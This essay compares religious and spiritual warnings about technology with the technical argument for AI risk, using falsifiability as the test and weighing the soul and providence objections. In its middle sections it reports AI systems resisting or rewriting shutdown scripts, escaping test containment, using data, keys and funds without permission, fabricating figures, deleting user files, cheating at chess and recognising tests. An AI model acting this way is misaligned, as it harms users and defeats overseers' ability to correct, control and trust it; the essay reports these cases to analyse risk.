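# Spiritual and religious accounts of the danger of technology, compared with technical accounts of AI risk

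## Two kinds of account and what makes a claim testable

Warnings that technology endangers people are older than the computer, and many come from religious and spiritual writers. The Austrian esoteric teacher Rudolf Steiner lectured on the danger in the early twentieth century, and Pope Leo XIV wrote about it in an encyclical, a formal papal letter, in May 2026. These writers tend to describe harm to things no instrument can measure directly, such as the soul or a person's openness to God. Many add that the soul, faith or God will limit the danger.

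Since about 2008, philosophers and computer scientists have developed a separate set of warnings about one technology, artificial intelligence. Their central argument, the technical account of AI risk, is that capable AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people may be unable to correct them. This argument does not depend on God or the soul. The two kinds of warning can sound alike because both describe humans losing control of what they have made, and people sometimes treat one as support for the other or dismiss both together. Neither response is justified until it is clear what each account claims and what could show it to be wrong.

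### The technical account, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate two ways in which AI might lead to human extinction. People might bring the disaster about themselves, by accident or by using AI to design something like a new pathogen. Or a system might pursue goals that clash with human interests and escape control. The technical account concerns the escape from control, and it runs as a chain:

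1. AI systems become capable. Capability means what a system can do, measured by its performance, so a system that plans well and writes good software counts as capable whether or not it has an inner life.
2. Training gives some of these systems goals that nobody chose.
3. Many different goals make the same few things useful, among them resources and staying in operation.
4. People fail to notice the unwanted goals, or notice them and cannot correct them.

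The last step in the chain is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a longer version of the chain, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as six claims about the years to 2070. The first two are that powerful systems that act on goals will become feasible to build, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that building an aligned system, one whose goals and behaviour match what people intend or value, will be much harder than building a misaligned one that still looks attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, the fifth is that this will scale up until humanity has lost all power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. A reader can accept the first four claims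 and still doubt the fifth.

The step about goals nobody chose is the least intuitive for a newcomer. Developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line. They reward some behaviour during training, and the system adjusts until it earns more reward. This can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward may fail to capture what the developers wanted. Thorstad cites a simulated agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Second, the reward may be sound, but the system may still learn the wrong lesson from it. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves. In a setting full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. These are toy systems, and Thorstad argues that a model trained on nearly all of human writing is much less likely to make such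 mistakes.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent system would not necessarily drop a goal because it seems foolish to people. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It would understand that people do not want the Earth turned into paperclips, and could use that knowledge to plan around them, but the knowledge would give it no reason to stop.

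*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses such scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. This objection weakens forecasts more than the thesis, which is about what is possible. If the systems people build always picked up decent values along with their knowledge, the thesis could be true and the danger still small. Thorstad offers some evidence in that direction. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. A defender of the technical account will reply that giving good moral reasons in conversation is a capability, and that the dispute is over what a system pursues when it acts.

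An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to a final goal. Most instrumental goals serve only particular final goals, but a few, which Bostrom calls convergent, are useful for almost any. The technical account depends on these convergent goals, and the standard example is avoiding shutdown. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, an AI that has ceased to exist cannot accomplish its objectives, whatever they are. A system whose goal was to make paperclips or cure cancer would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a built-in fear of death.

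Much of the academic dispute is about how far this reasoning reaches. Bostrom's formulation moves from the claim that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals to the claim that many agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad thinks this inference is too quick. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that seeks some power is also still far from one that would disempower all of humanity to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much unless one knows something about the agent's final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute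 power.

The last link is people's ability to detect and correct unwanted goals. Researchers still find it hard to identify a large system's goals from its inner workings, and a system with unwanted goals may have an incentive to hide them. If people do notice and try to shut down or retrain the system, it would have a reason to resist, according to the argument about instrumental goals.

### What a religious account may contain

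Religious accounts are rarely set out as numbered premises. A single sermon may combine a description of the danger, a recommended practice and a protective claim, meaning a claim that the human spirit, faith or God prevents or limits technological harm. For example, a preacher might tell a congregation that their phones are wearing away their ability to pray, that they should keep one day a week without screens, and that no device can capture a soul that belongs to God.

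Each part can be right or wrong on its own. Psychologists could study whether heavy phone users find it harder to concentrate in prayer. The preacher could be right or wrong about the soul whether or not a day without screens helps a family. The protective claim deserves the most care, because a person who believes it may skip a precaution.

### Popper's prohibitions and Flew's gardener

The testable content of a claim is the part that some possible observation would count against. This idea owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper, who came to it as a young man in Vienna in 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls that his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because they seemed to explain everything. He once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory at all, and Adler explained it at once, without having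 seen the child. Popper also considered a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain both men equally easily. Popper came to see this as a weakness, because a theory that fits every possible act gives no reason to expect one act over another.

Einstein's theory of gravitation made the risky prediction that light from a distant star would bend as it passed the Sun, so that the star would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the astronomer Arthur Eddington had found no such shift in 1919, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He asked people to agree in advance on which observations would refute their theory. He also described how people avoid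 refutation. An astrologer may word a prophecy so vaguely that it can hardly fail, and the followers of a failed prediction may reinterpret it until it fits.

*Theology & Falsification*, a 1950 paper by the English philosopher Antony Flew, applied a related question to religion. In its parable, two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers grow among weeds. One believes that a gardener tends it, and the other does not. They keep watch and see nobody. In case the gardener is invisible, they put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but they still detect nobody. The believer then says that the gardener is intangible, scentless and silent. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from none at all. Flew described a claim that is qualified repeatedly until nothing is left of it as dying a "death by a thousand qualifications".

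Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a claim that is compatible with everything that could happen denies nothing and therefore asserts nothing. His example was the statement that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child dies of an inoperable cancer, the believer explains that God's love is not merely human, or is beyond our understanding. Flew asked what would have to happen for the believer to give the statement up. According to Stephen Law's summary in *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, the charge is that such believers make no claim at all, rather than a false one.

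### Where the test runs out

Popper wanted to separate science from everything else, and he said that a theory that fails his test may still matter and may even develop into a testable one. Value judgements are largely untestable. Facts such as a machine's error rate bear on the claim "it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a prisoner goes free", but no measurement could refute it outright, and it may well be right. The technical account also ends with a value judgement. Carlsmith's sixth claim is that the loss of all human power would be a catastrophe, and Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny that a future without humanity would be one.

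Two Oxford philosophers answered Flew, and their replies appear with his paper in Flew, Hare and Mitchell's *Theology & Falsification* (1971). R. M. Hare conceded Flew's argument and turned to what he called a "blik", a basic attitude that no observation can overturn. His example was a lunatic convinced that all university dons want to murder him, who takes each kindly don as proof of their cunning. Hare thought it matters that our blik about dons is sane and the lunatic's is not, even though no experiment can settle it. He thought that trusting the steel in a car's steering rested on a blik too. Basil Mitchell still treated religious statements as assertions. He imagined a resistance fighter who meets a stranger, comes to trust him completely, and later sees him in police uniform handing patriots over to the enemy. The fighter still believes that the stranger is on his side. He admits that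 what he saw counts against this belief, and he feels the strain, but he does not let it count decisively. Mitchell's version seems closer to how many thoughtful believers talk. It also provides a useful check, since a person who feels no strain at all from contrary evidence has probably stopped making a claim.

Scientists also hold on to theories when predictions fail, and sometimes they are right to. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failure reveals an error somewhere without showing where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling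 on it. They calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

Popper came to accept much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he eventually allowed that scientists may adjust their background assumptions after a failure, and he objected only to adjustments made solely to save the theory. So explaining away one failed prediction does little to show that a belief is untestable. We have to ask whether the explanation could itself have been shown false, as the one about Vulcan was.

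### Four questions, and two sentences to try them on

Anyone comparing a religious warning with a technical one can ask the same things of both:

1. What is the danger?
2. What protects people from it?
3. What does the account recommend?
4. What would count against it?

The claim that "the human spirit will always prevail over the machine" is hard to test. The danger is unclear because the claim does not define the contest. Machines have long since won at chess, but a speaker who means the claim will say that the spirit was never in the chess. The claim treats the human spirit as the protection but recommends no action, so a listener could take it as a call to cultivate the spirit or as permission to do without safeguards. Any defeat could be temporary, because "always" sets no date. Even human extinction might not settle the matter for someone who believes that the spirit outlives the body.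 As in Flew's parable of the gardener, each qualification is easy to grant, but together they leave little of the original claim. The claim may still do people good as an attitude, in Hare's sense. Some related claims can be tested, for instance that people of strong faith are less easily swayed by a persuasive chatbot than other people are.

In the claim "this model will resist shutdown in some share of test runs", the danger is a system that keeps working when people want it to stop. The claim includes no protection or recommendation, though a tester can change the instructions and run the test again. Seeing no resistance in any run may be only weak evidence against the claim, because "some share" could be very small. If a model resists once in 10,000 runs, a tester who does 100 runs has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no resistance, and a defender of the claim can always ask for more runs.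 To be testable, the claim needs a set-up and a number. If it were "at least one run in ten, in this test" and were true, the chance of 100 independent runs without resistance would be at most about one in 38,000, so a defender who saw that result should give up the claim.

Testers have made claims of this more precise kind, and some have turned out to be false. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to comply, OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the three, resisted in none, while xAI's Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. A prediction that GPT-5 would defy a clear instruction in this test would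 therefore have been shown to be false.

Later tests found the same pattern. In November 2026 the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) of a Chinese model. The developer commissioned the assessment but had no power to revise it. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reported that the model rewrote the script meant to stop it in 40 per cent of the relevant runs without added guardrails. These were scripted tests, not ordinary use. *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet, gives a rate of 39 per cent for a sister model, V4.1 Flash, falling to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

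None of this automatically applies to the whole chain of argument. Thorstad observes that Schlatter's task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe, and some critics regard belief in the larger argument as a religion in disguise. Even the narrow claim can be defended against a failed test. The researchers who tested V4.1 Flash warned that it often seemed to recognise a test, so its behaviour there may not match its behaviour in normal use. If a test found no resistance, a defender could therefore say that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. That explanation might prove right, as the prediction of Neptune did, or wrong, as the prediction of Vulcan did. Checking it requires measuring separately how often the model recognises a test and whether it resists more when it does not.

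## The argument that a machine without a soul cannot think or want

The soul objection is the argument that machines cannot think or want because they have no soul. Someone who accepts it may respond to reading about models that resist shutdown by saying that there is nobody inside the machine to resist. Some people who accept it also conclude that a machine without wants can threaten people only if a person misuses it. That conclusion needs separate treatment, because it could be false even if machines cannot think or want.

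### Turing's theological objection

The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote the best-known statement of this argument in order to reject it. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He then went through the objections he anticipated, beginning with the theological one, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul. God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to animals or machines, the objection goes, so animals and machines cannot think.

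Turing rejected this argument entirely but tried to answer it in theological terms. He wrote that it seriously restricts God's omnipotence. Believers admit that God cannot make one equal to two, but Turing thought they should accept that God is free to give an elephant a soul. He supposed that God would do so only along with a mutation that gave the elephant a brain fit for a soul. By the same reasoning, Turing argued, engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. In both cases people would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

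The reply refutes the claim that a thinking machine is impossible, at least for anyone who believes in an all-powerful God, but it does not refute the weaker claim that God has in fact given souls only to human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds no especially good reason to expect God to give souls to certain computers, and no particularly good reason to rule it out. If a machine did think, a believer could conclude either that God had given it a soul or that thinking never needed one, and no experiment would show which was true.

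Turing's other reply was that people in Galileo's time had quoted the verse in the Book of Joshua in which the sun stands still, and a psalm about the earth's fixed foundations, as an adequate refutation of Copernicus. With later knowledge, that argument looks futile. This precedent works well where theology tries to settle a question of fact, such as whether a computer can hold a conversation. It has less force against belief in the soul itself, which the astronomers never refuted. The objection has kept some academic defenders, including Bringsjord (2010), who argued for it sixty years later in *God, souls, and Turing* and complained that Turing's supposed refutation was rapid.

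Turing also suspected that the theological argument appealed to people because it was comforting. The next objection on his list, which he called "Heads in the Sand", is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot exist. He thought that people like to believe humans are necessarily superior because then they could not lose command, and he connected the popularity of the theological argument with this feeling. A comforting motive does not make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely the step from a claim about souls to the conclusion that we are safe.

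### Three meanings of "no soul"

People who say that a machine has no soul may mean that it has no experience, that it has no real understanding, or that there is some task it will never perform. Only the claim about tasks can be tested.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the claim about experience eloquently in a 1949 lecture that Turing quoted. Jefferson said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse, and he dismissed the artificial signalling of such feelings as an easy contrivance. The evangelical article *Consciousness, AI, and the Imago Dei* similarly argues that even if people regularly mistook modern chatbots for human beings, this would not show that the chatbots were conscious as humans are. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical also denies that AI can feel joy or pain, as the Hindustan Times' *Pope, AI, and the many meanings of godhead* reports.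 These claims may well be true, but nothing a machine does could test them, because they discount its behaviour in advance.

Turing replied that by Jefferson's standard no one could be sure that other people think either, and that we rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". This reply is less decisive than he made it sound, because other people, unlike computers, have brains and childhoods like our own, which gives us some reason to believe they have feelings.

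Sullivan (2026) makes the claim about understanding in *Dignity vs. consciousness*, a Catholic response to current arguments about AI. She argues that our minds do more than process information because they grasp truth, goodness and beauty. The American philosopher John Searle gave a secular version in 1980, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. He follows a rulebook to match the symbols and passes out answers that seem fluent. He understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than he does. The thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so good answers from a real machine cannot refute it.

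Turing imagined questioning a machine the way an examiner questions a student to find out whether the student has merely learnt a text by heart. In his example, a machine that writes sonnets is asked why it compared someone to a summer's day when "a winter's day" would also scan, and it replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If "understanding" means whatever such questions detect, then the claim that machines lack it is a claim about how they perform a task, and we can test it.

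Turing also collected claims about tasks, such as that a machine would never have a sense of humour, learn from experience or do something really new. He thought the people who made them were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. The French philosopher René Descartes, who attributed reason to an immaterial soul, made an older and bolder claim in 1637. In the passage reproduced in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, he proposed two ways to tell a machine from a human being. A machine might utter words, but it could not arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. And however well it did some things, it would fail at others, because reason works on every occasion while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action. Descartes risked being proved wrong, as Popper would have wished. So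 did Landgrebe and Smith in 2022, when they called it "forever impossible" to emulate in a computer even the intelligence of crows or rabbits. Their reasons concern the mathematics of computer models and do not depend on the soul.

### What machines could do by late 2026

Descartes's test of conversation no longer separates people from machines. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators held simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a computer system, then judged which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. Turing had predicted a success rate of about 30 per cent. Interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, to be the human 23 per cent of the time.

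The result of a Turing test depends on its conditions. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant took the language model for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so short conversations may favour the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a later trial in which the Finnish language and culture were expected to trip a model up. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided. The sample is small, but this result conflicts with Descartes's expectation that a machine would fail every time.

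Recent AI results in mathematics bear on the claim that machines do nothing new. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounted in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain calculations are, which had been open since the late 1970s. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

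Progress on long tasks was quick but patchier. By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI estimated in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March.

Anyone who said that a machine without a soul could not hold a conversation or find an original proof was wrong. These achievements don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim about crows, because a crow flies, finds food and deals with other crows, and a program that proves theorems does none of this. A robot could still refute the claim by doing these things.

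When a machine does something a critic said it could not do, the critic can always say that the task never required real thought. Turing had already encountered this response. When he described a method by which a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things, people found the method "really rather base." A critic may fairly shift the claim from tasks to inner experience, but a claim about inner experience gives no ground for predicting what machines will fail to do next.

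Religious believers can consistently accept that computers may equal people at every mental task and still hold that only people have souls. The columnist Ross Douthat argued in May 2026 that capable machines also create a puzzle for materialists, who hold that consciousness evolved to serve some purpose. If intelligence can exist without self-awareness, he asks in *Metaphysical flux*, "why does the self exist at all?" The belief that only people have souls offers no safety, though, because the technical account of AI risk measures capability by performance.

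### How a chess program pursues what it does not want

In a 2014 essay, Searle wrote that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves "is not a real danger". He reasoned that we need to fear a malicious motive only if it is real, that no motive is real without consciousness, and that computers have no consciousness. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström grants the point about consciousness but disputes the rest of the argument.

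Häggström's everyday example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each resulting position. The scoring depends on many adjustable numbers, which the program tunes by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that win. It may come to give high scores to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file, the third column of the board. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", with the z standing for zombie. The program feels nothing about rooks or winning, but it still beats a human opponent who leaves the c-file undefended.

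Searle also admitted that a program might in principle duplicate all the behaviour of a human brain. Häggström points out that such a duplicate would form z-desires wherever a person would form desires, possibly including the z-desire to wipe out humanity. Searle could insist that the duplicate did not really want this, but he could not infer that it would act differently from a person who did.

The chess program shows that a system can pursue an end, and acquire new means to it, without wanting anything. It does not show how dangerous other systems' ends will be, since its moves affect only the game and do not stop its owner from turning it off. The orthogonality thesis allows for harmful ends, but whether actual systems acquire them is an empirical question.

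### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Some of that evidence also comes from chess, where researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, would sometimes cheat unprompted by tampering with the set-up around the game. Developers have since used such models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser.

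*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It began with a risk report covering February and March 2026. In 25 of the cases the agent both exceeded the scope of its task and concealed something, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, which answers the complaint that testers find only what they have provoked, though 18 of the cases come from METR's own evaluations of what models can do. METR believes most of the 24 cases from public documents happened in real use.

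The most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed came to light in July 2026. During testing, two of its models broke out of their contained environment and into several outside websites and platforms, according to the Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The models were trying to solve a test question, and one of their targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written some 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

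Later that month OpenAI began to publish such cases systematically, and by 16 October it had described 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that in one case a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, after the site had at first refused its request. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in the model's written reasoning, but it downloaded the data anyway. In June, another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI did not discover this until September.

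The stakes were low in some of the other cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that correctly answered a question about the sizes of lakes. When the user wanted a source, the model put its own file on the internet and cited that. Another model, which had to find a company's earnings figures, used somebody else's access key without permission, still failed to find the figures, and made them up.

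This evidence refutes the claim that an AI system does only what its users tell it to do. It does not establish how common misalignment is, since OpenAI warned that its reports do not show how often it occurs across its models. None of the six cases OpenAI published in mid-September had significant consequences, but ordinary users have been harmed. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor that classifies news reports of AI incidents, records a model that deleted people's files and entire working databases without their consent. METR judged that the agents it had studied were far from able to keep an unauthorised copy of themselves running against a determined effort to shut it down. The incidents therefore support the middle steps of the technical account, on unwanted goals and failures to notice them, much better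 than they support its catastrophic conclusion.

### Whether all the danger is human misuse

The best form of the soul objection can accept that all of these incidents happened. It holds that a computer has no will and so cannot be the author of anything it does. On this view, the incidents were the doing of the people who chose the training method, connected the agents to the internet and failed to watch them. According to Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle holds that computers have no will at all and endanger us only if we misuse them, as we can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

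Several religious writers took a similar direction in the autumn of 2026. In *Can Artificial Intelligence have a conscience?*, the Jesuit Pandikattu (2026) argues that the deeper question is whether we have enough conscience to govern the machines. In *Crossroads*, the religion columnist Terry Mattingly (2026) discusses HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He recalls that in the sequel, HAL's creator blames the killings on the people who had ordered it to lie.

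This view has real support. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks the automated programs that score models during training had probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program still gives the reward when it misses the cheating. People set up that scoring and chose the remedies, which included cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing. The objection is also right about responsibility, since nobody can put a language model on trial.

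The argument is much weaker as an account of where danger comes from. Misusing a tool means using it recklessly or for a bad purpose. The user who wanted earnings figures did neither, and nobody at OpenAI asked for hospital data taken without permission. Searle's own comparisons count against him here. A fire has no will, yet it can spread to a careful neighbour's house, and a nuclear reaction can run out of control while the operators are trying to stop it. In Mattingly's example, the officials who gave the order are to blame, but the crew needed protection from the computer.

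A defender could widen "misuse" to cover every mistake that developers make. No incident could then count against the claim, because people build every machine. The claim would also stop contradicting the technical account, in which unwanted goals come from training. The remaining dispute would be about precautions. People who expect danger only from bad users will try to keep AI away from those users, but readers of OpenAI's reports will also want to monitor agents whose users are honest.

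### The reply that models only mirror us

Another argument against blaming the machine is that it returns what people put into it. Scalia says in *AI*, a Catholic column, that nobody can infuse a God-given spirit into machinery and that AI "is simply humanity, presented in new packaging". On this view, a model that lies has learnt to do so from people.

Some evidence fits the mirror theory. One unreleased OpenAI model wrote a persona into its own working notes, describing itself as free of the roles that bind other chatbots and under no obligation to be subservient. Martin quotes the passage in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, and it reads like the science fiction in models' training data. The theory also predicts that bad text will produce bad behaviour, and there is some confirmation of this. The OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas'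 in AI Models* (2025) summarises research in which OpenAI's staff traced harmful "personas" to flawed training data. They found internal features associated with toxic output, and could detect and reverse the change in behaviour.

Models do not only mirror human text. Bengio explains the cheating in terms of rewards, and a model that earns reward for an undetected cheat will cheat more, whatever it has read. Häggström's chess program learnt to favour the c-file by playing against itself, with no human text to mirror. Copied behaviour can also do harm, since a person deceived by a model is no better off if the model learnt deceit from novels. Scalia herself does not find the idea reassuring, and concludes that people should not trust AI in matters of justice or mercy.

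The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel, a founder of the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, also denies that machines can become conscious in the way humans are, but he does not conclude that they are safe. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports on a paper he presented to an Evangelical Fellowship of India webinar on 16 October 2026. Samuel regards tool-making as part of God's design for humanity, but he warned that technology is now in danger of ruling the people it ought to serve. He also linked the reports of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules to the biblical story of human disobedience. This link gives no specific predictions about the next model, but Samuel takes the incidents seriously, which Searle's argument would have discouraged.

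### The fear that people will worship it

In *Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026), posted on 5 September, a religion scholar who blogs on the website Patheos as Religion Prof worried less that AI will become sentient and rebel than that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine". The phrase recalls the Bible's attacks on idols, which people carve and then bow down to. A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (religionprof, 2026), the same writer rejected comparisons with Skynet, the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and pointed to "the Humans Holding the Keys".

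Here the soul objection makes the machine seem more dangerous, the opposite of its effect in Searle's argument. An idol is dangerous because there is nothing divine in it, so the emptier the machine, the worse the mistake of revering it. Researchers could test this fear by finding out whether people defer to a chatbot as they would to an oracle, and whether they still do after it has been caught in an error. Douthat offers an anecdote in its favour. The biologist Richard Dawkins, a famous atheist, wrote that year about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and Douthat thought flattery had overwhelmed him. Douthat expects many people less sceptical than Dawkins to approach strong AI with something like supernatural awe.

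It is hard to say whether worship is a greater danger than disobedience, because nobody has measured the two on one scale. They can also make each other worse. The model that invented earnings figures presented them as data from the source the user had asked for, and a user who regards a chatbot as an oracle is unlikely to check them.

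## The argument that God will not let humanity be destroyed

Some Christians accept that AI agents disobey people and could do enormous damage, but believe that God would never let a machine destroy humanity. Their argument rests on providence, God's care and control over the course of history. It does not depend on what machines are or can do, so someone who rejects the soul objection can still accept it. Faithroot's *No AI won't wipe out humanity* (2023), an article on a Christian website, makes both arguments but prefers the one from providence. The article says that AI has no true sentient intelligence, but that this is little comfort because it leaves the power with human beings, who are the most likely to use it for evil. It offers instead the comfort of believing that "the decision about when this world ends lies with God alone".

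The argument has four steps:

1. God governs all of history, and technology is part of history.
2. In the Bible, God promises that humanity will last until an end that he has set.
3. God keeps his promises, and nothing can stop him from keeping them.
4. Therefore no technology can make humanity extinct before that end.

The promise comes mainly from the story of Noah. After the flood, in Genesis 8:21-22, God resolves never again to strike down every living creature, and says that seedtime and harvest will not cease while the earth remains. In Genesis 9:11 he promises that no flood will ever again destroy all life. The Book of Revelation describes God bringing about the end of the world while nations still live on the earth. Some readers add Matthew 24:21-22, where Jesus foretells a distress so great that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short. United Church of God's *Will Artificial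 Intelligence Destroy Mankind?* takes this to mean a tribulation capable of ending all human life, and predicts that even the nightmarish AIs of science fiction will eventually be possible. On this reading, people could destroy themselves, and only God's intervention would stop them.

The best-known evangelical document on AI makes a more cautious claim. The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" in April 2019, with about 65 evangelical leaders as initial endorsers (Christianity Today, 2019). According to the Christian Post, the statement tells Christians that they "must not fear the future or any technological development", because God is "sovereign over history" and nothing will ever supplant the image of God. The "image of God" is the Jewish and Christian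 teaching that human beings resemble God in a way that gives each of them dignity. The statement adds, in a sentence quoted by the Biblical Recorder, that no future advance in AI will usurp God as the Creator of life.

None of this rules out human extinction. A Christian who endorses the passage could believe that God will prevent extinction, which is the strong form of the argument, or only that God will remain in charge whatever happens. The second belief gives no particular reason to expect humanity to survive the century.

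### What the promise to Noah covers

In Genesis 9:11, God promises never again to destroy all life with a flood, but the verse does not mention fire, disease or machines. Genesis 8:21 is broader, but there God speaks only of what he himself will not do again, which is different from promising to stop humanity from destroying itself. A defender can reply that the promise would be hollow if God spared people from a second flood and then let something else kill them all. That is a reasonable way to read a promise, but it relies on an inference about what God must have meant rather than on what the text says.

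If God promised Noah only that humanity would continue, he could keep that promise even if a catastrophe killed almost everyone. In the biblical story, the human race goes on from the eight people who survive on the ark. An AI takeover that left a few thousand people alive under the control of machines would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not break the promise.

The Bible also does not say how long humanity has. Jesus says in Matthew 24:36 that nobody knows the day or the hour of the end. A believer therefore cannot rule out that God has set the end to come soon, or that a machine will bring it about. Faithroot admits this, and allows that God might choose to use AI as the direct cause of the end.

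Past catastrophes are a further difficulty for this argument. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and most of those who died believed in providence. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* draws encouragement from history, saying that God "has kept humanity from destroying itself despite its evil bent", though it concedes that nuclear bombs did great damage and that great harm may still lie ahead. Humanity's survival is weaker evidence of God's protection than it seems, because anyone able to look back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether or not God protects it.

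### Riedener's answer from Thomas Aquinas

The fullest theological treatment of the question, Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), concludes that Christians should work hard to prevent extinction. It starts from the work of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose thought still shapes much Christian ethics, and gives three reasons to think it would be very bad if people drove themselves extinct.

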